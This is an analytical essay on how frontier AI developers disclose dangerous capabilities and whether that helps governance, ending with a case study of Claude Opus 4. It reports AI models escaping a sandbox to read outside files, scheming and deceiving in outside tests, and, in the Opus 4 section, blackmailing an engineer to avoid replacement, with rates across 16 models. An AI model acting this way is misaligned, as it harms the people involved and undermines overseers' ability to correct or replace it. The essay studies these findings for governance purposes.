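# AI developers' disclosures of dangerous capabilities, and whether they help governance

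## What AI developers disclose about danger, and how disclosure is supposed to help

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some of these models have dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. The companies publish a good deal about these dangers, including test results, risk assessments, accounts of things that went wrong, and reasons for withholding a model from the general public.

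Outsiders need this material because the developer knows far more about its model than anyone else. Its staff use the model before release, can run versions without safeguards, and hold the logs. Everyone else has to decide whether to trust the model, buy it, regulate it or try to stop it, based mostly on what the developer chooses to tell them. Disclosure is meant to narrow the gap in knowledge and so improve governance, meaning how governments, customers and other outsiders steer what the companies do.

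### Six kinds of disclosure

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, requires safeguards during development for any model at its top level, Critical, even if the company does not plan to release it. Developers write frameworks before the models they will apply to and revise them often; Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Twelve companies had a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one. Frameworks contain no test results, though, and most companies state their thresholds in words rather than numbers. Microsoft, in a passage METR quotes, defends this approach as flexible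 while the science of risk assessment is young.

Developers publish a system card, which some companies call a model card, with a model to report its test results, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, came out on 1 September and runs to more than 200 pages. Anthropic's own staff ran most of the tests in it. System cards tend to omit the detail that a specialist would need to judge a test. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) drew up 28 reporting criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* to address this problem for chemical and biological tests. Developers can also update a card after publishing it. OpenAI (2026) added to its card for the model GPT-6 Astra on 22 and 29 September, some weeks after launch, and logged the changes.

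Anthropic also issues risk reports, which are periodic written arguments about the combined risk from all its models, including those used only inside the company. It published the first under its current policy in February 2026, with one appendix blacked out. The August edition covered the company's models and conduct only up to 15 July. METR had access to five passages missing from the public version when it prepared its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

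An incident report, which can be very short, describes something a model did or enabled that went wrong. In the September card, Anthropic said an outside testing partner had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed computing environment around it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the event low in severity. Developers normally write these reports from records that nobody else holds, and sometimes they write them late. The earliest of three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 dated from April. Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, complained in a letter to Anthropic that it had not fully explained which models, period and types of test were covered by the 141,006 test runs it had searched. Without those details, readers cannot calculate a rate from the three incidents.

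A restricted release is a developer's decision to give a model only to selected users because of what it could do. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations it had vetted and Claude Fable 5.2, the same model with stricter safeguards, to everyone. When Fable blocks a request about hacking or biology, an older model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). People without access can see that a model is restricted but cannot test the reason for the restriction.

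The loosest kind of disclosure is the general public warning, which executives or company blogs may issue at any time. Transformer's 2025 article *We need to know what's happening with AI* opens by reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI were warning that models were "on the cusp" of helping non-experts make biological weapons. Such a warning usually comes without a test or a score, and people drop its qualifications when they repeat it. OpenAI's wording, as METR quotes it, was limited to versions of the model without safeguards and to help with *known* biological threats, but Transformer's shorter version omits both limits.

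### From a test to a published sentence

Anthropic's September card describes a capability evaluation (a test of whether, and how strongly, a model has a dangerous capability) in enough detail for a reader to follow it from start to finish. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-class specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

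Nobody can test either thing directly, so staff choose substitutes. For the lower threshold, Anthropic used two long virology planning tasks, a set of virology questions with images, and a test of designing DNA that evades screening at synthesis companies. For the higher one, it used two tasks from the biotechnology firm Dyno Therapeutics, including an RNA design exercise that 57 people from the field had also attempted. Experts also tried to get weapons-related help from the model and rated the results. Staff have to judge whether each substitute resembles the danger. For example, Anthropic plans to retire the DNA test because it doubts that a high score means a design would work in a laboratory.

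The testers also have to get the model to perform at its best. A model that refuses to answer scores badly whatever it knows, so for many of the tests they used an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, and even that sometimes refused. Limits on time and computing power can also lower a model's score. On the RNA task, the model had two hours of tool use and a budget of one million tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes). *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the resources and raised the possibility that the model could have done better. The model's score on this task is therefore best read as a minimum.

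Comparing scores with thresholds can require judgment. The comparison was fairly straightforward for the virology tasks, where Anthropic had set 0.80 as the mark of notable capability and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. The model also scored 0.58 on the image questions, compared with an expert average of 0.221, but on the DNA test it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic concluded from these mixed results that the model "may cross" the lower threshold, and applied the matching safeguards as a precaution.

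The model also passed the marks for the higher threshold. On the RNA task, it beat the 75th percentile of the human participants. On Dyno's other task, predicting which altered virus shells would assemble properly, it outperformed a specialised protein model. Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. It treats these marks as early indicators that are necessary but not sufficient, so the decision depended on the assessments of people who had worked with the model. They reported that it had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, misread published research and produced laboratory plans that ignored practical limits. The biologists' median rating of its helpfulness was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and no expert gave it a 4, the rating for a world-leading specialist.

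A 16-hour exercise on a crop disease pointed the other way. Generalist and specialist biologists each worked with the model and with someone skilled in using it, and the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Anthropic accepted that the generalists had largely closed the gap in expertise, and noted that the specialists kept a modest edge. Another company could have put more emphasis on how far the gap had closed.

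The *Review of the CB risk determination* agreed with the verdict but found its basis narrow: perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemistry, and no sign that an outside body had checked the claim. When Anthropic reached the same verdict on its next model in November, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) also agreed, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. The question is fair, because a reader of either card cannot work out beforehand which scores would have led to the opposite conclusion.

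The company also decides what to remove before publication. Some redactions are easy to defend, such as removing a working DNA design that would help an attacker. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls the general problem a transparency-security trade-off. But redaction can also remove the evidence for a conclusion. Anthropic relied partly on internal measures of its own pace to judge whether the model dramatically speeds up AI research, and it redacted many of those measures from the public risk report as sensitive.

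Finally, the wording differs between the body of the card and its executive summary. Deep in the card, Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the lower threshold. In the executive summary, the part most people read, the company judged that the model "has" the capability, a more alarming conclusion.

OpenAI's assessment of its model Astra went through similar stages but reached a different result. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. That level covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. By 1 September, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model "meets" that level. In the meantime, Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of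 turning known software flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that material from the test had leaked into the model's training, so they built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. In expert-led trials, Astra then broke out of a hardened browser and took control of an operating system.

The phrases place the burden of proof differently. A company that says it "cannot rule out" a capability treats doubt as a reason to act. Anthropic did this at its lower threshold. At the higher threshold, it concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model fell below it, but still gave the model more extensive biology safeguards than weaker models had.

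### From publication to changed conduct

For a disclosure to improve governance, four steps have to happen in order, and any of them can fail. The developer has to publish the finding, someone able to judge it has to read it, that person or body has to act on it, and the developer has to change what it does.

Disclosure can fail because a report is late, missing or too thin to assess. It can also fail less visibly, when readers miss important findings in a long report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), counted 186 pages in the August edition, almost all of them new material. The Norwegian research institute Simula compared Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Mythos 5, with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic's card included, beneath a reassuring headline, a finding by the UK's AI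 Security Institute that the model was about seven times more likely than older ones to compromise safety research tasks. Simula also noted that outsiders could not reproduce several of the best benchmark results, a problem it found across the industry.

The readers best able to understand a developer's findings do not always need them to be published. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) points out that several developers share details of their tests privately with government AI institutes. When a finding is shared only in this way, the public cannot tell whether anyone acted on it.

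Casar read Anthropic's July incident disclosure and sent the company questions on 10 August. It replied on 24 August. In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar wrote that Anthropic had withheld the logs and had failed to answer most of his questions in full. He had asked, for instance, how often in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorised container. He set a new deadline, but a single member of Congress cannot compel an answer. Disclosure may also work less formally, by prompting competitors to check their own records. According to the letter, Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search.

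Even when a developer really changes its conduct, publication may have had little to do with it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training, tighter isolation of the company's research systems, and monitoring that used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI attributed these substantial changes to a security incident involving its models and to its own early test results on Astra, both of which it would have known about without publishing anything.

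### Two views of openness

Supporters of openness think publication helps even when a disclosure produces no response, because it gives outsiders evidence and a standard to which they can hold the company. Transformer argued that outside experts can catch mistakes in testing that well-meaning developers miss, and that biosecurity specialists and officials need early notice to prepare. The standard may matter more than any single result. Anthropic used to set its threshold for novel weapons at AI that could "significantly help" people make them, and later raised it to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported the change, along with the company's admission that its models may already give significant help. A journalist could make that comparison only because Anthropic had published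 its policy. Mowshowitz, who had expected little from risk reports, came to think that Anthropic was revealing alarming facts it could have kept to itself, provided that it was not leaving out the worst.

Critics can point to the same rewritten threshold, which the company changed even though outsiders could see the change. On this view, disclosure mainly shapes what the public thinks of a developer, while the company still makes the decisions. Its staff choose the tests, set the thresholds, decide what to cut and word the conclusions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends the safeguards. According to Anthropic's record of policy changes, the trust that oversees the company has been able to request an outside review of risk reports since April 2026, and it also approves the choice of reviewers. The Next Web found that the trust had not yet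 requested a review when the August report came out. A long and frank document can make a company look accountable even when nobody outside has the power to overrule it, and can weaken the case for giving anyone that power.

Some who favour openness accept much of this. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework", and for that reason wanted more disclosure and outside audits. The research organisation GovAI took a similar middle position in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its assessment of the policy that introduced risk reports. It valued the reports for transparency but noted that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It added that other developers might copy the reports, or might cite Anthropic's revised policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

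## How to tell an informative disclosure from a reputational one

GovAI's complaint that risk reports rest largely on what the company says about itself applies to most of what developers publish. Outsiders can still learn from this material by asking whether the developer would have published the same thing if the facts had been different. The disclosure is informative if the developer would have been less likely to publish it, and readers should then change their estimate of the risk. It is reputational if the developer would have published much the same thing anyway because of how it makes the company look. Most disclosures fall somewhere in between, and one document can contain sentences of both kinds.

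### The test in Bayes's rule

Bayes's rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. In terms of odds, it is:

odds after the statement = odds before it × (probability of the statement if the claim is true ÷ probability of the statement if the claim is false)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. When it equals 1, the company was as likely to make the statement either way, so the reader learns nothing from it, even if the wording is grave. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) calls such a signal neutral.

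Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous. The company would warn the public 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 60% of the time if it were not, perhaps because warnings attract attention. (The numbers here and in the worked examples below are invented.) Out of 1,000 such models, 300 are dangerous, and the company warns about 270 of them. It also warns about 420 of the other 700. Only 270 of the 690 warnings are correct, so a warning should raise the reader's estimate from 30% to 39%.

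Now suppose that false warnings hurt the company, because customers leave or officials start asking questions, and it makes them only 10% of the time. That leaves 70 false warnings against 270 true ones, so confidence that a warning is true should rise to 79%, even if the company used exactly the same words in both cases.

Reassurances work the same way. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a model is safe, and the company publishes a "low risk" finding 95% of the time if the model is safe and 80% of the time if it is not. The finding raises the reader's confidence only to 91%. If outside reviewers, such as METR for parts of Anthropic's risk reports, cut the 80% to 20%, the finding raises confidence to 98%, and the remaining chance of danger is about 2% instead of about 9%.

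| Statement | Belief beforehand | Published if the claim is true | Published if it is false | Belief after publication | Belief if nothing appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, false ones cheap | 30% dangerous | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| Warning, false ones costly | 30% dangerous | 90% | 10% | 79% | 5% |
| "Low risk", company's word alone | 90% safe | 95% | 80% | 91% | 69% |
| "Low risk", with outside review | 90% safe | 95% | 20% | 98% | 36% |

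The last column comes from the same calculation. Under strict review, a missing reassurance is alarming because a safe model would almost always have received one.

The 80% figure can be high even if every developer is honest. An honest developer with weak tests will report "low risk" for a dangerous model because its tests missed the danger. A reader of a reassuring disclosure should therefore ask how likely the tests were to catch the problem, as well as whether the company is sincere.

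In real cases nobody knows these probabilities, and people who disagree about a warning often disagree about one of them. Someone who regards talk of danger as marketing puts the chance of a false warning near 60% or above, while someone who thinks warnings hurt sales puts it near 10%. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls part of what they are arguing about "fakeability", meaning how hard it is to send a signal without doing the thing it stands for. The paper also points out that a signal's meaning can shift as incentives change, so a company's past record is only a rough guide to these probabilities.

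### What readers should make of silence

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in the early 1980s that readers should treat silence as bad news, and that once they do, everyone has a reason to disclose.

In a simple example, five developers have models with safety scores of 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. Readers know the five scores but not which developer has which. Each developer can prove its score or say nothing, and each wants readers to think well of its model. If all five stay silent, readers assume each model has the average score, 60. The developers with 100 and 80 gain by publishing their scores, so they do. The average of the remaining three is now 40, so the developer with 60 publishes too. The average of the last two is 30, so the developer with 40 also publishes. Only the developer with 20 stays silent, and readers can infer its score.

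In Milgrom's version, a seller holds several facts about a product and may conceal any of them but may not misreport them. He proves that in equilibrium, when neither side could do better by changing its behaviour, the seller conceals nothing that matters to the buyer. If a seller reports only that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer may infer that the product does not exceed the standard by much. Similarly, a reader of a system card could infer that a score the developer describes only as "below our threshold" is not far below it, since a developer with a much lower score would have had good reason to print it.

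AI developers do not disclose everything, so at least one of the assumptions must fail. One assumption is that the buyer can detect when the seller is withholding information. Outsiders rarely know which tests a developer's staff ran or what the company's logs contain. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this kind of uncertainty is enough to stop the chain of disclosures. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* illustrates the point with a seller whose quality test is occasionally inconclusive. When the test shows that the product is poor, the seller says nothing, and buyers cannot tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive.

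The earlier example shows how much a developer with a bad result can gain from this. Suppose there are ten developers, two at each score, and only one of each pair has a usable test result. The five without results must stay silent, and their models' average score is 60. The developers with results of 40 and 20 can stay silent too, which lowers the silent group's average to about 51. Even a reader who reasons perfectly will then credit the model that scored 20 with about 51. The developer with a proven 60 still publishes, because 60 is above that average. A developer could undo this effect by committing in advance to publish the results of named tests for every model, because readers would then know that a result existed.

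Another assumption is that published claims are true. Milgrom suggests that a product demonstration or a truth-in-advertising law could guarantee this. Readers of AI test results usually have neither another party's measurement to compare nor enough detail to repeat the test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party, and 96.5% of the results they examined lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. Most of these benchmarks don't concern weapons or hacking, but dangerous-capability tests are unlikely to be easier to repeat, since developers often keep the questions secret for good reason.

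The argument also assumes that readers are sceptical, and people are less sceptical than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had volunteers play a game in which a sender could reveal private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers judged silent senders too favourably unless they received repeated feedback. Senders expected this, and their expectations were accurate on average. Regulators and journalists have more experience and more at stake, so it is hard to know how far results from a simple laboratory game apply to them. But they seldom get the feedback that helped the receivers, because the truth about an undisclosed test may never become public.

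Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the seller's facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the seller always reports the most favourable ones. Since even informed readers have limited time, this is a reason to be wary of the short summary at the front of a 200-page card. Simula complained that a worrying outside finding appeared beneath a reassuring headline in the Mythos 5 card, which fits the pattern. The summary of Anthropic's September card does not fit, because it was more alarming than the body on the lower weapons threshold.

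### Costly signals

A developer can give outsiders reason to believe it by doing something that would be too damaging for a company that was bluffing. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied this idea to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that will bring the sender a political, reputational or monetary loss if it backs down.

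CSET distinguishes four ways of bearing such a cost. A company ties its hands by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test its models. It sinks costs by paying at the start, for example to build testing facilities. Instalment costs come later, as when a company commits to verifying a system for as long as people use it. Reducible costs also come at the start, but the company can recover them over time. CSET's example is investment in models that are easier to interpret.

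The paper's best-known passage compares two decisions by AI companies. In March 2023 OpenAI released its model GPT-4 with a long report, the *GPT-4 System Card*, in which it was frank about the model's faults, including text that was convincing but subtly false and a greater skill at giving illicit advice. According to CSET, researchers received the card well, but it did less to convince a wider audience that OpenAI was committed to safety. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT four months earlier without safety testing in comparable detail, and the launch had pushed competitors to hurry. Google, for instance, created a faster route through its internal reviews. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET classed this as an instalment cost and thought it made Anthropic's safety commitments more credible, because the company had given up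 possible revenue. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on OpenAI's board at the time.

Anthropic's delay was evidence about the company's priorities and might help outsiders decide whether to trust it, but it revealed almost nothing about what Claude could do. OpenAI's card may have failed as a signal of good intentions, but it contained specific and unflattering facts about GPT-4, which made it more useful for judging whether the model was dangerous. It is unclear how much Anthropic gave up by waiting, since a young company can have other reasons to wait, or whether the delay slowed anyone else down.

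To be informative, a disclosure must burden a company more if its claim is false than if it is true. A 200-page system card takes a great deal of staff time, but a large developer can spare that time whether or not its model is dangerous, so the card's length is weak evidence. A promise to publish the results of particular tests is better evidence, because keeping it hurts the company only when the results are bad. Restricted releases are harder to interpret. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Anthropic gave up sales by doing so, but it also advertised the model's power.

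Delaying a release to report on a model can also become more expensive over time. The digital rights group CDT (2025) told a California working group that voluntary transparency is inherently unstable, partly because more capable models may earn more, which raises the cost of any delay. A developer that still waited would send a stronger signal, but fewer developers would choose to wait. In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it had promised to hold back a potentially catastrophic model, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Under the revised wording, the commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. The promise now constrains the company less, because outsiders cannot observe that belief and would struggle to show that the promise had been broken.

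### What makes a test result checkable

Developers can also make false reassurance less likely by publishing enough detail for a specialist to find mistakes. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, sets out what that detail should be. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Their standard has 28 criteria, and a report can get full, half or no credit on each. Five kinds of information matter most for judging a conclusion.

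A report should name the threat that a test is meant to represent, including who the attacker is, what sort of weapon they want and which of the model's abilities would help them. Otherwise, readers may mistake a narrow result for a broad one, an error that Stanford HAI, a research institute, finds common across AI evaluation. In safety testing, readers could wrongly conclude from a high score on virology questions that a novice could do the laboratory work, or from a low score on one narrow task that a model is safe.

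The score should come with the number of runs and a margin of error. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends reporting both the average and the best run in most cases, because a single dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm.

A model's score means little without a comparison, and the most useful one is usually with people. Readers need to know how many people took the test, their qualifications, how long they had and whether they had any reason to try hard. Tired or poorly motivated experts score below their ability, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

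Readers also need to know how hard the testers tried to get the model to perform well, including which version they used, which safeguards were on, what tools and time the model had, and how they wrote its instructions. Saying only that staff used "custom fine-tuning" (extra training for the test) is much less helpful than describing the data and method.

Finally, the developer should state what result would have changed its conclusion, and ideally should have filed that rule with an outside body before testing. The rule can be conclusive in only one direction. In one of the standard's examples, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test that is easier than real laboratory work. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks the dangerous ability, but one that scores higher may or may not have it, so the developer has to test further.

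Consider how these requirements would change a typical vague claim: "We tested the model extensively and found that it does not provide meaningful help with biological weapons." An invented developer could replace it with this:

> We wanted to know whether the model could coach a science graduate with no virology training through growing a known virus. As a stand-in, we used 200 short-answer questions about failed virology experiments, which cannot measure hands-on skill. We tested a version without safeguards, gave it web search and ten minutes per question, and spent six weeks improving its instructions. It refused no questions. It averaged 34% over ten runs (95% confidence interval 28% to 40%), with a best run of 39%. Twenty virologists with doctorates, whom we paid extra for good scores, each answered a random 40 of the questions with web search and averaged 57%. Before testing, we told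 the UK's AI Security Institute that we would treat the model as dangerous if it averaged 45% or more. We conclude that the model is below that level, and expect better instructions to add about five points within six months.

A specialist can challenge almost every sentence of the second version. They could ask why 45% is the right figure when a graduate might need much less than expert help, or whether another month of work on the instructions would have raised the score. A developer with a dangerous model could still publish the paragraph, but it would have to choose a visibly bad test or misstate several specific facts, one of which the Institute could contradict.

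*STREAM (ChemBio)* does not penalise a developer for leaving out details that would help an attacker, provided the developer gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. This limits how much a developer can hide by calling it sensitive.

The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for a thorough account of a useless test, and a high mark does not mean that a model is safe. The standard does help readers find the weak point in a document. Anthropic's September card, for instance, did well on scores and human comparisons but was weakest on the last requirement, because it did not state what would have reversed the verdict on the higher weapons threshold.

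### Seeing, understanding and holding to account

Some philosophers and social scientists doubt that better reports would solve the problem. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that transparency reduces secrecy but may not reduce deception, which damages trust more. People who know that the public will read everything they write may write more guardedly. A large amount of unsorted information can also make it harder for readers to judge whom to believe. She thinks institutions should aim to be trustworthy and to give people a way to check that they are.

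Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) makes a related argument about algorithms, that seeing inside a system is different from understanding it and that even its designers may be unable to explain what it does. It also argues that disclosure has little effect when nobody has the power to act on it, and that repeatedly exposing problems nobody fixes can make the public cynical. These arguments also apply to frontier models. Developers cannot fully explain why a model scores as it does, so publishing the score does not give readers the explanation. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on system cards from several companies, describes a milder form of this problem. A card can be candid and detailed but still leave the public with a "summary of institutional judgement" when readers cannot follow the steps from a measured behaviour to the decision to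 release.

Supporters of disclosure can accept most of this, since few of them think publication is sufficient. Most people will never understand a virology test, but they do not have to if some independent specialists do and can say publicly what is wrong with it. Reporting standards try to supply something close to what O'Neill demands, which is information that people can assess. Facts are no less necessary when the power to act is missing, because even a regulator with full legal authority would not know where to use it without evidence.

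This reply does not resolve the critics' worry that openness weakens the case for such authority. Whether openness does so depends on how officials and the public behave, and neither Bayes's rule nor a reporting standard can settle that question. Casar's exchange with Anthropic gives some support to each side. He could ask about the incidents only because the company had disclosed them, but he had no way to make it answer.

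## Claude Opus 4, 2025: a blackmail test and a precautionary safeguard

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, with a system card that contained two alarming findings. In a fictional office scenario, the model repeatedly threatened to expose an engineer's affair. In a separate trial, it helped participants plan a biological weapon well enough that Anthropic could not rule out a dangerous capability. The blackmail was widely reported, but only the biological finding affected the safeguards that Anthropic applied.

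### The test and the headlines

The model played an assistant at a fictional company and could read the company's emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing its values, and did so more often when they implied that the new system had different values.

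The testers had deliberately left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. Anthropic wrote that when the model had more options, it strongly preferred ethical means, such as emailing pleas to people who could reverse the decision. The company called extreme actions such as blackmail "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models, and found that the model nearly always acted openly. It concluded that its concerns did not amount to a major new risk, but conceded that a more capable model with more powerful tools might pose somewhat more risk.

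The 84% is the rate of blackmail in one scenario that staff had built to produce it. "Rare" describes how often they saw such behaviour outside scenarios of that kind. Neither is an estimate of how often customers would encounter blackmail, because that would also depend on how often real assistants end up in such a situation, which the test did not measure.

Headlines about the blackmail test left out its fictional setting. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, mentioned a "fictional test" only in the summary below the headline. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) presented a tendency as an ability, since almost any chatbot can write a threatening email. The Decoder opened by linking the model's stricter safeguards to "escape attempts, blackmail, and autonomous whistleblowing", and only then explained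 that the safeguards concern weapons.

The card also included a more concerning finding from Apollo Research, an outside testing group that Anthropic had hired to examine an early version of the model. Apollo found that this version schemed and deceived so often that it advised against deploying it, even inside the company. Anthropic attributed most of this behavior to an excessive readiness to follow harmful instructions. It said it had since largely fixed the fault, partly by restoring a dataset that staff had accidentally left out of training. But it had no results from Apollo's tests on the finished model, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's own tests for evidence that the fix had worked. Anthropic disclosed both Apollo's advice and the missing dataset even though they could hurt its reputation.

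### The same dilemma for other companies' models

In June 2025 Anthropic put 16 models from several developers through a similar scenario, 100 times each. In one version, staff told the model to serve American interests, and it then learned that a new executive would replace it that day with a system with opposite aims. The emails suggested that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the rest of the board was unreachable. In another version, the model had no assigned goal and the replacement shared its priorities.

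| Model | Blackmail with replacement and conflicting goals | Blackmail with replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

When there was neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

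Other companies' models had the same problem, so readers who had decided in May that Anthropic's model was unusually treacherous were mistaken. Anthropic had published its test, and the lack of similar news about rival models was no evidence that they behaved better. Anthropic had an interest in showing that rival models shared the problem, but it published its code so that others could check the result. Its staff had also refined the prompts on two Claude models, which probably biased the comparison against Claude.

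The study only partly cleared Anthropic. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers said all leading models behaved similarly, but four of the 16 models blackmailed in 15% of runs or fewer. Without the conflict of goals, Opus 4 blackmailed more often than any other model, while GPT-4.1 stopped almost completely.

Another doubt is whether the model was just playing a part. nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on the Alignment Forum, easily got Opus 4 to act as a deceptive AI and argued that it had learned the role from texts about it, including Anthropic's own papers. In Anthropic's study, staff asked Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. If it had only been playing along with the test, it should have blackmailed more often when it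 stated that it was in one, though a model's stated beliefs may not drive its behaviour. A model playing a part could still do the same damage if it had access to a real email account.

### A trial of help with biological weapons

Anthropic's second finding came from several tests. The most direct was a controlled trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The others could also use either Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, both with safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet group 42% and the Opus group 63%, but every participant made critical errors.

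Anthropic measured the benefit, or "uplift", by dividing each group's score by the control group's, which gave 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. In its threat analysis, Anthropic had set the limit of acceptable risk at 2.8 and the start of significant additional risk at 5. Opus 4 was below the limit, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out the danger. This caution was reasonable because the groups were so small. If the control group had averaged 20% instead of 25%, Opus 4's uplift would have been above 3.

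The other tests gave mixed results. On the two long virology tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72, against Anthropic's threshold of 0.80. It answered 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons better than experts did, well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. Biosecurity specialists at Deloitte saw substantially more risk at some steps towards a weapon, but they also saw mistakes that would have stopped many attackers.

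This threshold corresponded roughly to CB-1, the lower weapons threshold in the September 2026 card. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. The company was still investigating, and might return to its ordinary protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. The choice of words made no difference to the safeguards, because Anthropic's policy required the higher standard even for a model not yet shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold.

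Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, was less guarded in an interview reproduced by Longterm Wiki. He talked about someone trying to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and said "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". The trial could not show this, because the participants only wrote plans and did no laboratory work.

### What Anthropic switched on

The stricter standard, which Anthropic called AI Safety Level 3, had separate measures against misuse and theft. To prevent misuse, separate AI models called classifiers read users' requests and Opus 4's answers and block a narrow range of harmful material, which at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also searches past conversations for jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) and pays outsiders to report them. Vetted users can get exemptions. When Anthropic repeated the biology questions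 from an earlier safety test with the new measures on, the measures blocked every harmful answer.

Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. For example, two people must authorise access to the weights, and limits on the flow of outgoing data make it harder to copy such large files unnoticed. Outside researchers could test the classifiers through the reward programme, but the public had to take most of the security measures on trust.

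Publication did not cause Anthropic to adopt the stricter protections, and the trial may not have either. After releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company had already largely decided to give its next top model these protections even if it had not determined that they were necessary, and the test results supported that decision.

### The AI Lab Watch critique

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that developers publish test results without explaining why those results imply safety. The complaint also covered OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but several of the examples came from the Opus 4 card.

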